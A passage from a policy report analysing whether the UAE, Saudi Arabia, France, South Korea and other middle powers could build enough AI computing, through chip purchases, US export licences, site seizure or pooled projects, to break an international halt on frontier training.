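Unlike China, which can make some of its own AI chips, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia make none. They do have money, cheap energy and governments that want very large data centres at home. They buy their chips from American companies on terms that the US government sets. If a state can break a halt just by having chips on its territory, both countries will soon be able to do so.

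### The campuses

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5 GW AI campus there, nearly 40 times the average power draw of the Grok 4 training run. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, the Emirates' national AI company, leads the consortium of investors and builders. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that at full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

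Construction has started only on the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project involving OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its first 200 MW were due to start running in 2026. The rest of the planned capacity may look quite different from the original plan, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE. Officials now expect to spread the remaining capacity across the country, with air defences and some sites underground. They are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

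Hardened sites would also make a halt more difficult to enforce. Inspectors could still count chips housed inside a mountain if the government let them in, but a coalition trying to disable those chips by force would face the defences built against Iran.

Saudi Arabia's projects are smaller and at an earlier stage. The state controls both shareholders of its national AI company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, holds 51% and the oil company Aramco holds 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

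| Site | Planned size | Status in late 2026 | Owner or lead company | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | 1 GW under construction, first 200 MW due in 2026 | G42 leads | Emirati agencies and companies, among others |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | 100 MW under construction, opening from late 2027 | DataVolt will own and operate it | Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, for up to 50 MW |
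| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, perhaps 200 MW | Out to tender | Humain | None announced |

The Saudi entries come from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), and Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain aims for 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The 2027 target looks very optimistic because Humain's Oxagon site will only begin to open at the end of that year.

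### Licensed chips and delivered chips

In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). A GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, does the work of at least two H100s, so each licence covers at least 70,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips could repeat the Grok 4 training run in five to seven months.

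Deliveries are harder to establish. Microsoft said in late 2025 that its Emirati data centres held the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or roughly 7,000 H100s, and that it had a licence for almost three times as many more. Humain planned to start installing its first 6,000 Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2026, followed from mid-2027 by about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). An unnamed American customer has reserved 50 MW of the second batch, probably about 15,000 chips, which would leave Humain fewer than half of the two batches' 27,000 chips for its own cloud.

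The Saudi order can also be used to estimate how many chips a site could hold. Humain's first 6,000 chips need 14 MW, or 2.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 86,000 Blackwell chips, which is more than G42's licence covers and enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in two or three months. A full gigawatt would hold about 430,000 chips, which could match the estimated largest runs of mid-2026, at 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP, in under three months.

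### How Washington decides who gets chips

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, among them Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier. Each had a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, although companies that met American security standards could apply to exceed it. An approved American cloud company could place no more than 7% of its AI computing in any one middle-tier country.

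A cap of that size would have helped a halt only a little. A government with 50,000 H100s could still have repeated the Grok 4 run in seven to ten months, though it could not have kept up with the runs of 2026. The rule never took effect in practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

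Bilateral deals took its place. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the November 2025 licences as part of an American policy of "Compute Diplomacy". The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (Mondaq), the approvals depend on the Emirates matching their AI projects at home with investment in American ones.

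In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a group of countries that it otherwise mostly reserves for close allies. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but listed buyers who are exempt, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* sets out:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or contractors;
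- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI;
- G42 and Core42, G42's cloud business, for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval.

The exemption for some private Emirati companies ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. Other private Emirati companies must ask BIS for approval through a process it has not yet defined (National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*). Saudi Arabia did not get a similar upgrade and still needs licences.

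The November 2026 rule requires a supplier to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to a data centre in any country that will rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of computing power, or about 750 H100s at their combined maximum, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work across linked sites. BIS also began to require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the licence requirement for the Emirates remains, as does the exemption for approved buyers.

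These conditions still apply after a chip is sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that a foreign data centre may need new American authorisation to start renting chips it has already installed to restricted customers. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), officials say they may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower export status. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and that it backed a bill to change this, so a court may doubt that it has the authority to regulate these rentals.

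American officials designed these restrictions to keep computing power away from China. The customer rule does not prevent the Emirati government from training its own model on chips in Abu Dhabi, so a halt would need an extra condition. The January 2025 rule also controlled exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced models, but BIS removed that control in November 2026.

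### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, four days after BIS released its rule, Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries. He then said that they could, but that he would put "a tremendous tax" on them. He argued that China would "take all of them". AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) adds that he singled out a project in Finland, saying his administration would not allow it. He did not name a project in the Gulf.

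Trump could carry out the threat, but he may not. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out that only Congress can impose taxes, and that such a law would be hard to pass because the opposing party controls both houses. Trump doesn't need a tax to stop the Gulf projects, though, since BIS could withdraw the July exemptions and refuse new licences. That would reverse a policy his administration had spent 18 months building and upset a partner that has invested heavily in American data centres.

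A ban on American companies alone could give the Gulf governments more control over the chips in their countries. If Microsoft and Oracle left but G42 and Humain could still buy, there would be fewer chips in the region and local companies would own a larger share of them. Anyone who wants a halt should therefore care more about who receives the chips than about the builders' nationality.

### Hosting chips and controlling them

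A state can host chips on its territory without controlling what they compute. American companies will probably decide that for most of the planned capacity in the Emirates, and an American government that had joined a halt could order them to stop. But the Emirati government controls the land, the power supply and the police, so it could take over the data centers.

If the host government seized the site once the first gigawatt was running, it would have enough chips to match the largest training runs of 2026. The American operators could cut off access and delete their software within minutes. That would delay a new program, but much of the software for training models is free, and a government with physical control of the site could reinstall it. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch.

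The chips would then have to run without the manufacturer's help. Hardware in large clusters fails often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to hardware. Meta still finished the run. A government without replacements could take parts from broken servers, much as Russian airlines have taken parts from some Western aircraft to keep others flying since sanctions cut off the supply in 2022. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, nearly three quarters would still work after three years.

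Scher and colleagues count on chips outside the treaty breaking or becoming outdated within a few years. The claim that they would become outdated is less convincing during a halt. A chip becomes outdated because rivals have better ones, and if nobody is training larger models, a 2026 chip remains good enough to train a model better than those that existed when the halt began. The shrinking stock could even train better models each year, so long as someone kept improving the training methods. Wear would matter over a halt meant to last decades, but a training run takes months.

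### Local models and the people who build them

A shortage of researchers would probably be a bigger obstacle than hardware failures. The best-documented large Gulf model is Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released in September 2023. A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which for Falcon is 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP. By the usual estimates, GPT-4, released six months earlier, took five or six times as much. Grok 4 took about 130 times as much.

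Falcon 180B would already have broken the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, so the Emirates could choose what to train without owning the chips. A halt therefore has to cover rented computing as well as chips inside the country.

Gulf developers have concentrated on smaller models since then. The institute's Falcon-H1 models of 2025 have at most 34 billion parameters. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released the same year, has 32 billion and was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Humain's chat service began with ALLaM, an Arabic-first model with 34 billion parameters. These models are useful but well behind the best American and Chinese ones, and customers seem to see them that way too. ADNOC, the Emirati state oil company, already has a system based on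 a 70-billion-parameter language model, but in November 2026 it announced that it would use OpenAI's platform to coordinate production and trade (UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026)).

The teams behind these models show that the Emirates can staff a training project of moderate size. Nobody has shown that it has a team the size of DeepSeek's that could reach the frontier. Money could close the gap, but foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the Emirates' population and many of the researchers it would need. After a seizure in breach of a halt, foreign researchers could leave, or their own governments could threaten to prosecute them.

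But a seizure might spare a new team much of the work. If an operator kept copies of its models in Abu Dhabi to serve local customers, the government could try to take the weights along with the chips. If it succeeded, it would have a frontier model and would only need to train it further. Encryption and good security could prevent this. Operators could also keep their strongest models in the United States, though their Gulf customers would get somewhat worse service.

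### Why seizure is unlikely, and why it may be unnecessary

The Emirati government could not hide a seizure of Stargate UAE, because the site is huge, Iran has published a map of it, and it lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. The Emirates would lose its chip supply and risk both its investments in the United States and American military help during a conflict with Iran. The government also signed the San Francisco Declaration. A seizure would make sense only if the government expected an enormous gain very quickly, and superintelligence is one of the few prizes that might seem to offer one.

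The more plausible danger is that the two governments will get their own chips lawfully. The Emirati armed forces can already buy advanced American chips without a licence, and the country's national security adviser controls G42. The Saudi state owns Humain, and the National Infrastructure Fund is lending it money for about 25 MW of chips, or roughly 10,000 Blackwells. Neither government would have to seize chips like these to use them, but both would break their agreements with Washington if they ignored its security conditions.

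The chip quantities are still modest. Humain's first 6,000 chips amount to about 12,000 H100-equivalents, which would take more than three years to repeat the Grok 4 training run but only about ten days to do one the size of DeepSeek-R1's. After two more years of improvement in training methods, the same chips could train a model as good as Grok 4 in four and a half months, if Humain had the staff. The 35,000 chips that each company may buy would cut those four and a half months to about three weeks.

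Neither state could clearly break a halt in late 2026, but both could come much closer within two or three years if chip deliveries continue. The United States can still slow them down, since every further chip needs an American supplier, but in July 2026 it helped the Emirates move faster instead.

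## France, South Korea and other states with state-backed models

France and South Korea have engineers who have trained large models from scratch, industrial companies willing to invest in them, and public funding, but their training clusters hold only a few thousand chips. The United Kingdom, Japan, India, Canada, Germany and Israel are in a similar position, though their models mostly trail the French and Korean ones. The Gulf monarchies, by contrast, are getting chips faster than they can find people to use them.

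### France

Two former Meta researchers and one from Google's DeepMind founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advises the company, lists five equity rounds of €105 million, €385 million, €600 million, €1.7 billion and €3 billion, totaling about €5.8 billion ($6.6 billion). That is roughly one and a half times the price of the chips for a training run like Grok 4's, and Mistral also has to pay for staff, buildings and electricity.

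Mistral's latest funding round, in September 2026, valued the company at more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led it with the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Landauro and Howcroft describe as EU-backed in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists many other investors, including Nvidia, several American venture funds and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. The French state invests through its investment bank, Bpifrance, which already held shares before the 2025 round, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). ASML paid €1.3 billion for 11% of the company that year. The French state therefore owns a small share of Mistral but does not appear to control it.

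Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January 2026, which the ministry's AI agency manages. When Mistral previewed its newest model, Large 4, in October, it gave state authorities and selected security firms separate private access. Mistral thus fits the definition of a state-backed program, but only just, since the government is one customer and one shareholder among many. The government's role could grow in a crisis, because a 2023 law widened its power to requisition goods and services when it sees a threat to the nation.

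Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. These chips are equivalent to at least 7,600 H100s. The cluster would cross the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days, but it would need about five years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Mistral trained its previous model, Large 3, released ten months earlier, on 3,000 H200s (NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* gives the figure), which are about as fast as H100s. The new cluster is therefore about two and a half times as powerful as the old one. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it grew nearly fourfold over those ten months, so Mistral fell further behind on computing power despite its growth.

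Large 4's results are respectable for a cluster of that size. It scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the leader in late September. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China. At least five downloadable Chinese models scored higher, from 39 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 46 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 42 and is less than a third the size of Large 4.

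Large 4 did better on cybersecurity. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real software vulnerability and then repairing it. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero because they refuse the task, so the result is weak evidence of which model is more capable. On the broader cybersecurity index, Large 4 scored 50 and the leaders scored 56.

France's largest effect on a halt may come from the model weights Mistral publishes. It released those of Large 4 on 29 October, and News.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that the licence lets anyone train the model further, though selling it as a hosted service requires a separate agreement. A government with a few hundred chips can now start from a trillion-parameter model instead of from nothing. A Mistral vice-president presents this as an advantage, because it is much harder to cut off access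 to a model once its weights have been widely copied. It would be just as hard to enforce a halt on those copies. The published examples run Large 4 on eight GPUs, so one server with eight Blackwells can run it, and that is about equal to the 16 H100s above which the draft treaty would require monitoring.

Mistral plans to own much more computing power. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that it borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. If spent entirely on chips at $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the loan would buy about 28,000, three to four times the Large 4 cluster. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) says the company will build up to 1 GW by 2030, the planned size of Stargate UAE. Chips for 1 GW would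 cost about $26 billion, four times all the equity Mistral has raised, so the plan depends on customers or governments who have not yet paid.

France has little trouble with electricity. In 2024 it exported about 90 terawatt-hours more than it imported, an average of 10 GW.

### South Korea

South Korea's government is more directly involved than France's. In June 2025 it launched a competition to build a "sovereign" model, one that Korean companies train and control. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Five teams started, and evaluators have eliminated some at each stage. Naver Cloud and NC AI, two of the best-known developers, were eliminated in January 2026, and the start-up Motif Technologies joined in an extra selection round.

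The second evaluation, in August, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the opinions of ten experts and 25 for tests by users. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. Motif did not, although its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest at the time of any model from outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Officials marked it down for usability. These criteria are reasonable for choosing a model for hospitals and factories but poor for finding the team most likely to reach the frontier.

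The ministry also had to respond to suspicions that teams had tuned their models to the test. It asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

Officials point to a narrowing gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world. Newspim's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* reports that the best Korean model scored 32 in January, against 51 for the leader, GPT-5.2, and that the scores in August were 47 and 63. The Korean score rose from 63% of the leader's to 75%, still far short of the 95% target. The 47 belonged to Motif, the team that the government dropped the same day. The target is also hard to interpret, because an index score is not a percentage of anything in particular. The August scores come from an older version of the index, so Motif's 47 is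 not comparable with Mistral's 38.

The South Korean teams did this with few chips. The government lent each team 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised each about 1,000 for the second half. Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) reports that renting 1,000 for six months costs about 40 billion won, or $30 million. The three teams' government-supplied chips together have less computing power than the cluster that trained Large 4, but one team's 1,000 chips would still exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks.

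In October the government announced a much larger, separate frontier program, on which it plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) starting in March 2027. The existing competition will continue, with two finalists chosen in February. The new program's budget consists of 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Participating companies must match the government's money.

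The price looks strangely high at about $290,000 a chip, nearly ten times that of an H100. Either the budget also covers servers, buildings and years of electricity, or officials are counting something other than single chips. Assuming a Vera Rubin chip does the work of four H100s, the cluster will equal 40,000 H100s and could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a year. After two more years of improvement in training methods, it could train an equally good model in about 40 days. The cluster would need only about 33 MW, judging by Humain's order for the same chips.

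The program's purpose is less clear. Nam reports that it aims to compete with leading Chinese open models, which would put South Korea well behind the Americans. But President Lee Jae Myung told parliament on 2 November that he wanted "world-leading performance" from a model he called a "national strategic asset" (The Straits Times, *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*, 2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has said that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider, and he also cites cyberattacks as a reason for the program. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, had alarmed Korean officials earlier in the year.

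Korean critics mostly say that the government is wasting money by running two programs. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University adds in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) that next year's frontier will differ from today's, so the government should say what it is aiming at. Under a halt, South Korea would know exactly which models it had to beat, and those models would stop improving while its 10,000 chips arrived.

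South Korea also has a chip-making advantage over the other states in this group. Samsung supplies much of the world's memory and runs one of the few factories that can make advanced processors. Korean start-ups such as FuriosaAI, which works with Upstage, design AI chips. If Nvidia stopped deliveries, the country could probably make its own training chip within a few years, as long as the Dutch machines already in its factories kept running. But FuriosaAI's chips are for running models, and nobody has trained a large model on Korean hardware. A coalition that tried to cut off South Korea's chip supply would also lose much of the memory its own chips use.

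### Six more states

The machines in the table below are mostly ones that governments had paid for or announced by 2025. The table includes rough figures for average electricity output because a training run the size of Grok 4's draws about 0.13 GW.

| State | Public computing | A leading domestic model | Researchers | Average electricity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI in Bristol, 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | None close to Large 4 | Google DeepMind's headquarters, strong universities | 33 GW |
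| Japan | ABCI 3.0, 6,128 H200s | NTT's tsuzumi 2, 30 billion parameters | Company labs, and start-ups such as Preferred Networks and Sakana AI | 115 GW |
| India | About 38,000 GPUs of several kinds, which the government subsidises | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model | Very many engineers, a large share of the best abroad | 230 GW |
| Canada | C$705 million set aside for a public AI supercomputer | Cohere's Command A, 111 billion parameters | Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto | 70 GW |
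| Germany | JUPITER, 24,000 GH200s | Aleph Alpha's models, much smaller than Large 4 | Strong universities, the image-model company Black Forest Labs | 55 GW |
| Israel | A partly state-funded site with 4,000 Blackwells | AI21's Jamba Large, 398 billion parameters | AI21, and Nvidia's largest engineering centre outside the United States | 9 GW |

All of these states have enough electricity to repeat the Grok 4 training run, which would take about 1.4% of national output even in Israel. They are limited by computing power. ABCI would need six and a half years to repeat the run, and Isambard-AI would need seven. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, could do it in 20 months if the scientists who share it gave up all their time on it. India has more computing power in total, but its chips belong to many cloud companies, and some are unsuited to large training runs.

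The United Kingdom is unusual in having some of the world's best researchers but no frontier company. DeepMind's staff in London help build Gemini for Google, which holds the weights and owns the chips. In a halt, the British government could forbid these staff to continue, which would matter a great deal, but it could not easily order them to build a British equivalent because it would have neither the chips nor the code.

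The Biden administration's chip export rule, since abandoned, put the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Germany in its top tier, along with France and South Korea. Like the Gulf states, India and Israel were in the middle tier, which had caps on chip imports.

### Plans for a joint model

Several of these countries could share the cost of a model that none of them can afford alone. The best-known proposal is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which is hosted by Oxford's AI governance initiative and counts the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among its 29 authors. It uses the term "bridge powers" for countries that have talent and industry but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. These countries can import closed American models, which Washington can withdraw, or use open models, which lag behind and may stop being released.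 They can also back national champions, as France and South Korea do, but this is expensive and duplicates work. The *Blueprint* proposes a partnership modelled on CERN or Airbus, with a few core sites and shared rights to the results.

Epoch AI's database of known clusters listed 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States as of October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These totals are far too low because the database misses most chips. Epoch's later estimate for China is about nine times higher. If the other countries' chips are missing at the same rate, the G7 without the United States had something like 700,000, but American cloud companies own much of that and customers are already using it. The 79,000 may be closer to what governments could gather. Both figures exclude South Korea, India and Israel, which are not in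 the G7.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to four clusters. The last column assumes that training methods keep improving threefold a year, a pace that a halt on research would slow.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat Grok 4's run | Time to match the estimated largest runs of mid-2026 | The same, after two years of better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, as used for Large 4 | 7,600 | 5 years | 26 years | 3 years |
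| JUPITER | 24,000 | 20 months | 8 years | 11 months |
| South Korea's planned cluster | 40,000 | 1 year | 5 years | 7 months |
| G7 without the United States, pooled | 79,000 | 6 months | 2½ years | 3 months |

The pooled cluster is faster than any national one, but only about twice as fast as what South Korea plans to buy for itself. The pooled chips are also in different countries. Abecassis and colleagues expect to link data centres across borders for some of the work, and mention French and British computing centres that already train models together without moving their data. Linked sites lose some efficiency, so the last row is a best case.

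The partners hoped to have far more soon. The blueprint relies on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Leicht (2026) complains in *The Moonshot* that the European Commission has since made the idea unambitious. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that "sufficient computing power" in practice means American-made chips. The United States could therefore veto the project unless the project's members found a way to retaliate.

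Leicht, a critic of such projects, estimates that one would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on three million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres, which would need 5 to 6 GW of power. He allots $65 billion to staff and $80 billion to what he calls bribes to keep the support of voters and industries. He warns that his chip figures may be far off and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. He thinks no single country could carry out such a project, and he does not expect anyone to try.

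Leicht's estimate and the blueprint's both describe the cost of keeping up with American companies that never stop, but breaking a halt would cost much less. At Leicht's prices of nearly $100,000 for a chip and its share of a data centre, a cluster big enough to train Grok 4 would cost $5 billion to $7 billion, about 1% of his total. Funding for South Korea's frontier program would reach that range if companies fully matched the government's money. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no bridge power could sustain a frontier program without a wartime economy. They may be right, but during a halt a state would have to pass the frontier only once.

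### Where the most-cited researchers come from

Abecassis and colleagues also claim that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They suggest that bridge powers could "call home" a large share, perhaps a majority, of the field's leading people. If that were so, a shortage of talent would hardly limit these states.

The count of 87 comes from the 100 most-cited people on Google Scholar who used the tag "machine learning" as of 25 October 2025. According to a note in the paper, it includes anyone who works at an institution outside the United States and China or who originally came from outside them. A Canadian who has spent 20 years at Stanford therefore counts, as does an American in Toronto. The paper doesn't break the total down by criterion, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 87 work outside the two countries.

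Some of the 87 may also come from countries that would never join the partnership, such as Iran or Russia. A researcher from either country working in the United States would count as being from "outside the United States and China", but the French and Canadian governments would not be calling that person home.

Citations are a loose measure of who can build a frontier model. They accumulate over a career and favour professors who wrote the standard papers on a subject, and researchers choose their own tags. The people who know how to keep a 100,000-chip run going often publish nothing, since their employers keep the methods secret. A list of famous professors overlaps only partly with the few hundred people who are probably critical to frontier development. The blueprint makes a better argument about talent with the example of Meta, which struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty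 of computing, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers.

For a halt, where researchers live matters more than where they come from, because it decides which government can order them to stop. Foreign researchers in California are therefore under American control. Leicht's staffing plan shows how hard it would be to move them while American companies are still hiring. He would offer about seven founders packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each and pay 150 senior researchers $5 million to $8 million a year. He would also compensate everyone for the shares they left behind.

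A halt is the one situation in which the origin of AI companies' foreign staff could matter a lot. If the United States stopped its companies from training larger models, their shares would fall, the interesting work would end, and offers from abroad would look better. Many foreign staff are on work visas that depend on their employer, and someone on the common H-1B visa usually has only 60 days to find a new job after losing the old one. A badly designed halt could send a few hundred of the world's most skilled AI workers back to Paris, Seoul, Toronto and Bangalore within a couple of months. This risk is a strong reason for a treaty to start MIRI's funded jobs on the first day, and for the United States to let those people stay.

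### One bloc or many states

Whether to count these countries separately or as a bloc depends mostly on how much computing power it takes to pass the frontier. If a few thousand chips are enough, France, South Korea, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and Israel can each do it alone, and a bloc is irrelevant. If it takes hundreds of thousands, none can do it alone, and all that matters is whether they would act together. Blocs matter most between these extremes, at around the 79,000 H100-equivalents in the blueprint's pool.

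The European Union is the group of states that could best be counted as one party to a halt. Its members share a market, so chips and researchers can move from Lyon to Munich without permission, and if a halt bound France but not Germany, work would immediately move across the border. EU money already goes to Mistral, and the Commission enforces one AI law for all members. The EU's non-nuclear-weapon states also set a precedent for joint inspection when they signed one agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency through Euratom, the European nuclear body. But national governments control defence, so a French military program would remain under French control even if the EU signed a halt.

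Membership of the wider bloc is less certain. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to join a common project but doubts that South Korea, Japan or the United Kingdom reliably would. All three depend on American protection, and Washington could offer any of them data centres and easier chip purchases to stay out. If Japan and the United Kingdom did so, the blueprint's G7 pool would lose two of its six members. So far, companies have gone further than governments. Samsung led the latest investment in Mistral, and ASML holds shares in it.

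A bloc could be more dangerous than its members. Leicht wants the project to protect itself by threatening to cut off the Dutch machines and, if East Asia joined, the memory chips that American AI companies need. He means this "coercion shield" to keep chips flowing to an honest commercial project, but it would work as well for a bloc that decided to ignore a halt. Other states can keep chips from France, but they would find it much harder to keep them from a group that included the Netherlands and South Korea, because that group could stop the rest of the world from making chips.

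A joint program would be easier to monitor, though. A treaty body could inspect a few core sites instead of a dozen national ones, and each member would see what the others were doing. If these countries are going to build frontier models anyway, anyone who wants to keep a halt possible should probably prefer that they do it together and in public.

### Would alliances and open politics prevent a covert program?

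People who worry about hidden programs tend to worry more about China than about France or Canada, with some reason. Five months before its program was due to begin, South Korea's government announced how many chips it would buy, and a lawmaker had already publicly attacked its strategy. Mistral publicly discloses how many chips it trains on. Its shareholders include a Korean conglomerate, a Dutch manufacturer, American funds and the state of Luxembourg, and it would be hard to divert its main cluster for months without any of them asking why. Nvidia also knows roughly how many chips it has sold to each of these countries, and the US government can ask for those figures.

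A democracy can still hide an expensive military project. In the 1970s successive British governments kept Chevaline, a £1 billion upgrade to Britain's nuclear missiles, from Parliament until a minister revealed it in 1980. The chips for a training run like Grok 4's would cost $3 billion to $4.3 billion, or 5% to 8% of South Korea's proposed defence budget for 2027. That spending would be difficult to hide in one year but much easier to hide over five. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would need about $36 million of chips, less than a thousandth of the same budget, and no parliament would notice it. Open politics therefore protects a halt fairly well if passing the frontier takes a hundred thousand chips, but hardly at all if it takes a thousand. Openness is least reliable in Israel, which has a free press but also military censors, and has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

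An ally that cheated on a halt would risk losing American protection, which matters more to Seoul or Tokyo than any sanction. But allies share intelligence and probably spy on each other less than they spy on China, so the United States might be slow to notice a British program and slower to punish it. The alliances are also under strain. The US government's June 2026 order that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals gave every ally a reason to want a model that Washington could not switch off. Bloomberg reported that the order added to European fears, and Leicht wrote his plan in response to it.

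A state with that motive is more likely to defy a halt openly than to cheat in secret. If the French government thought a halt would leave France permanently dependent on American and Chinese models, it could refuse to sign, as it refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. It could keep funding Mistral openly, so inspectors and spies would have nothing to uncover. The United States would have to decide whether to stop Nvidia's sales to an ally, and the Netherlands whether to help.

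## Russia, Iran and North Korea

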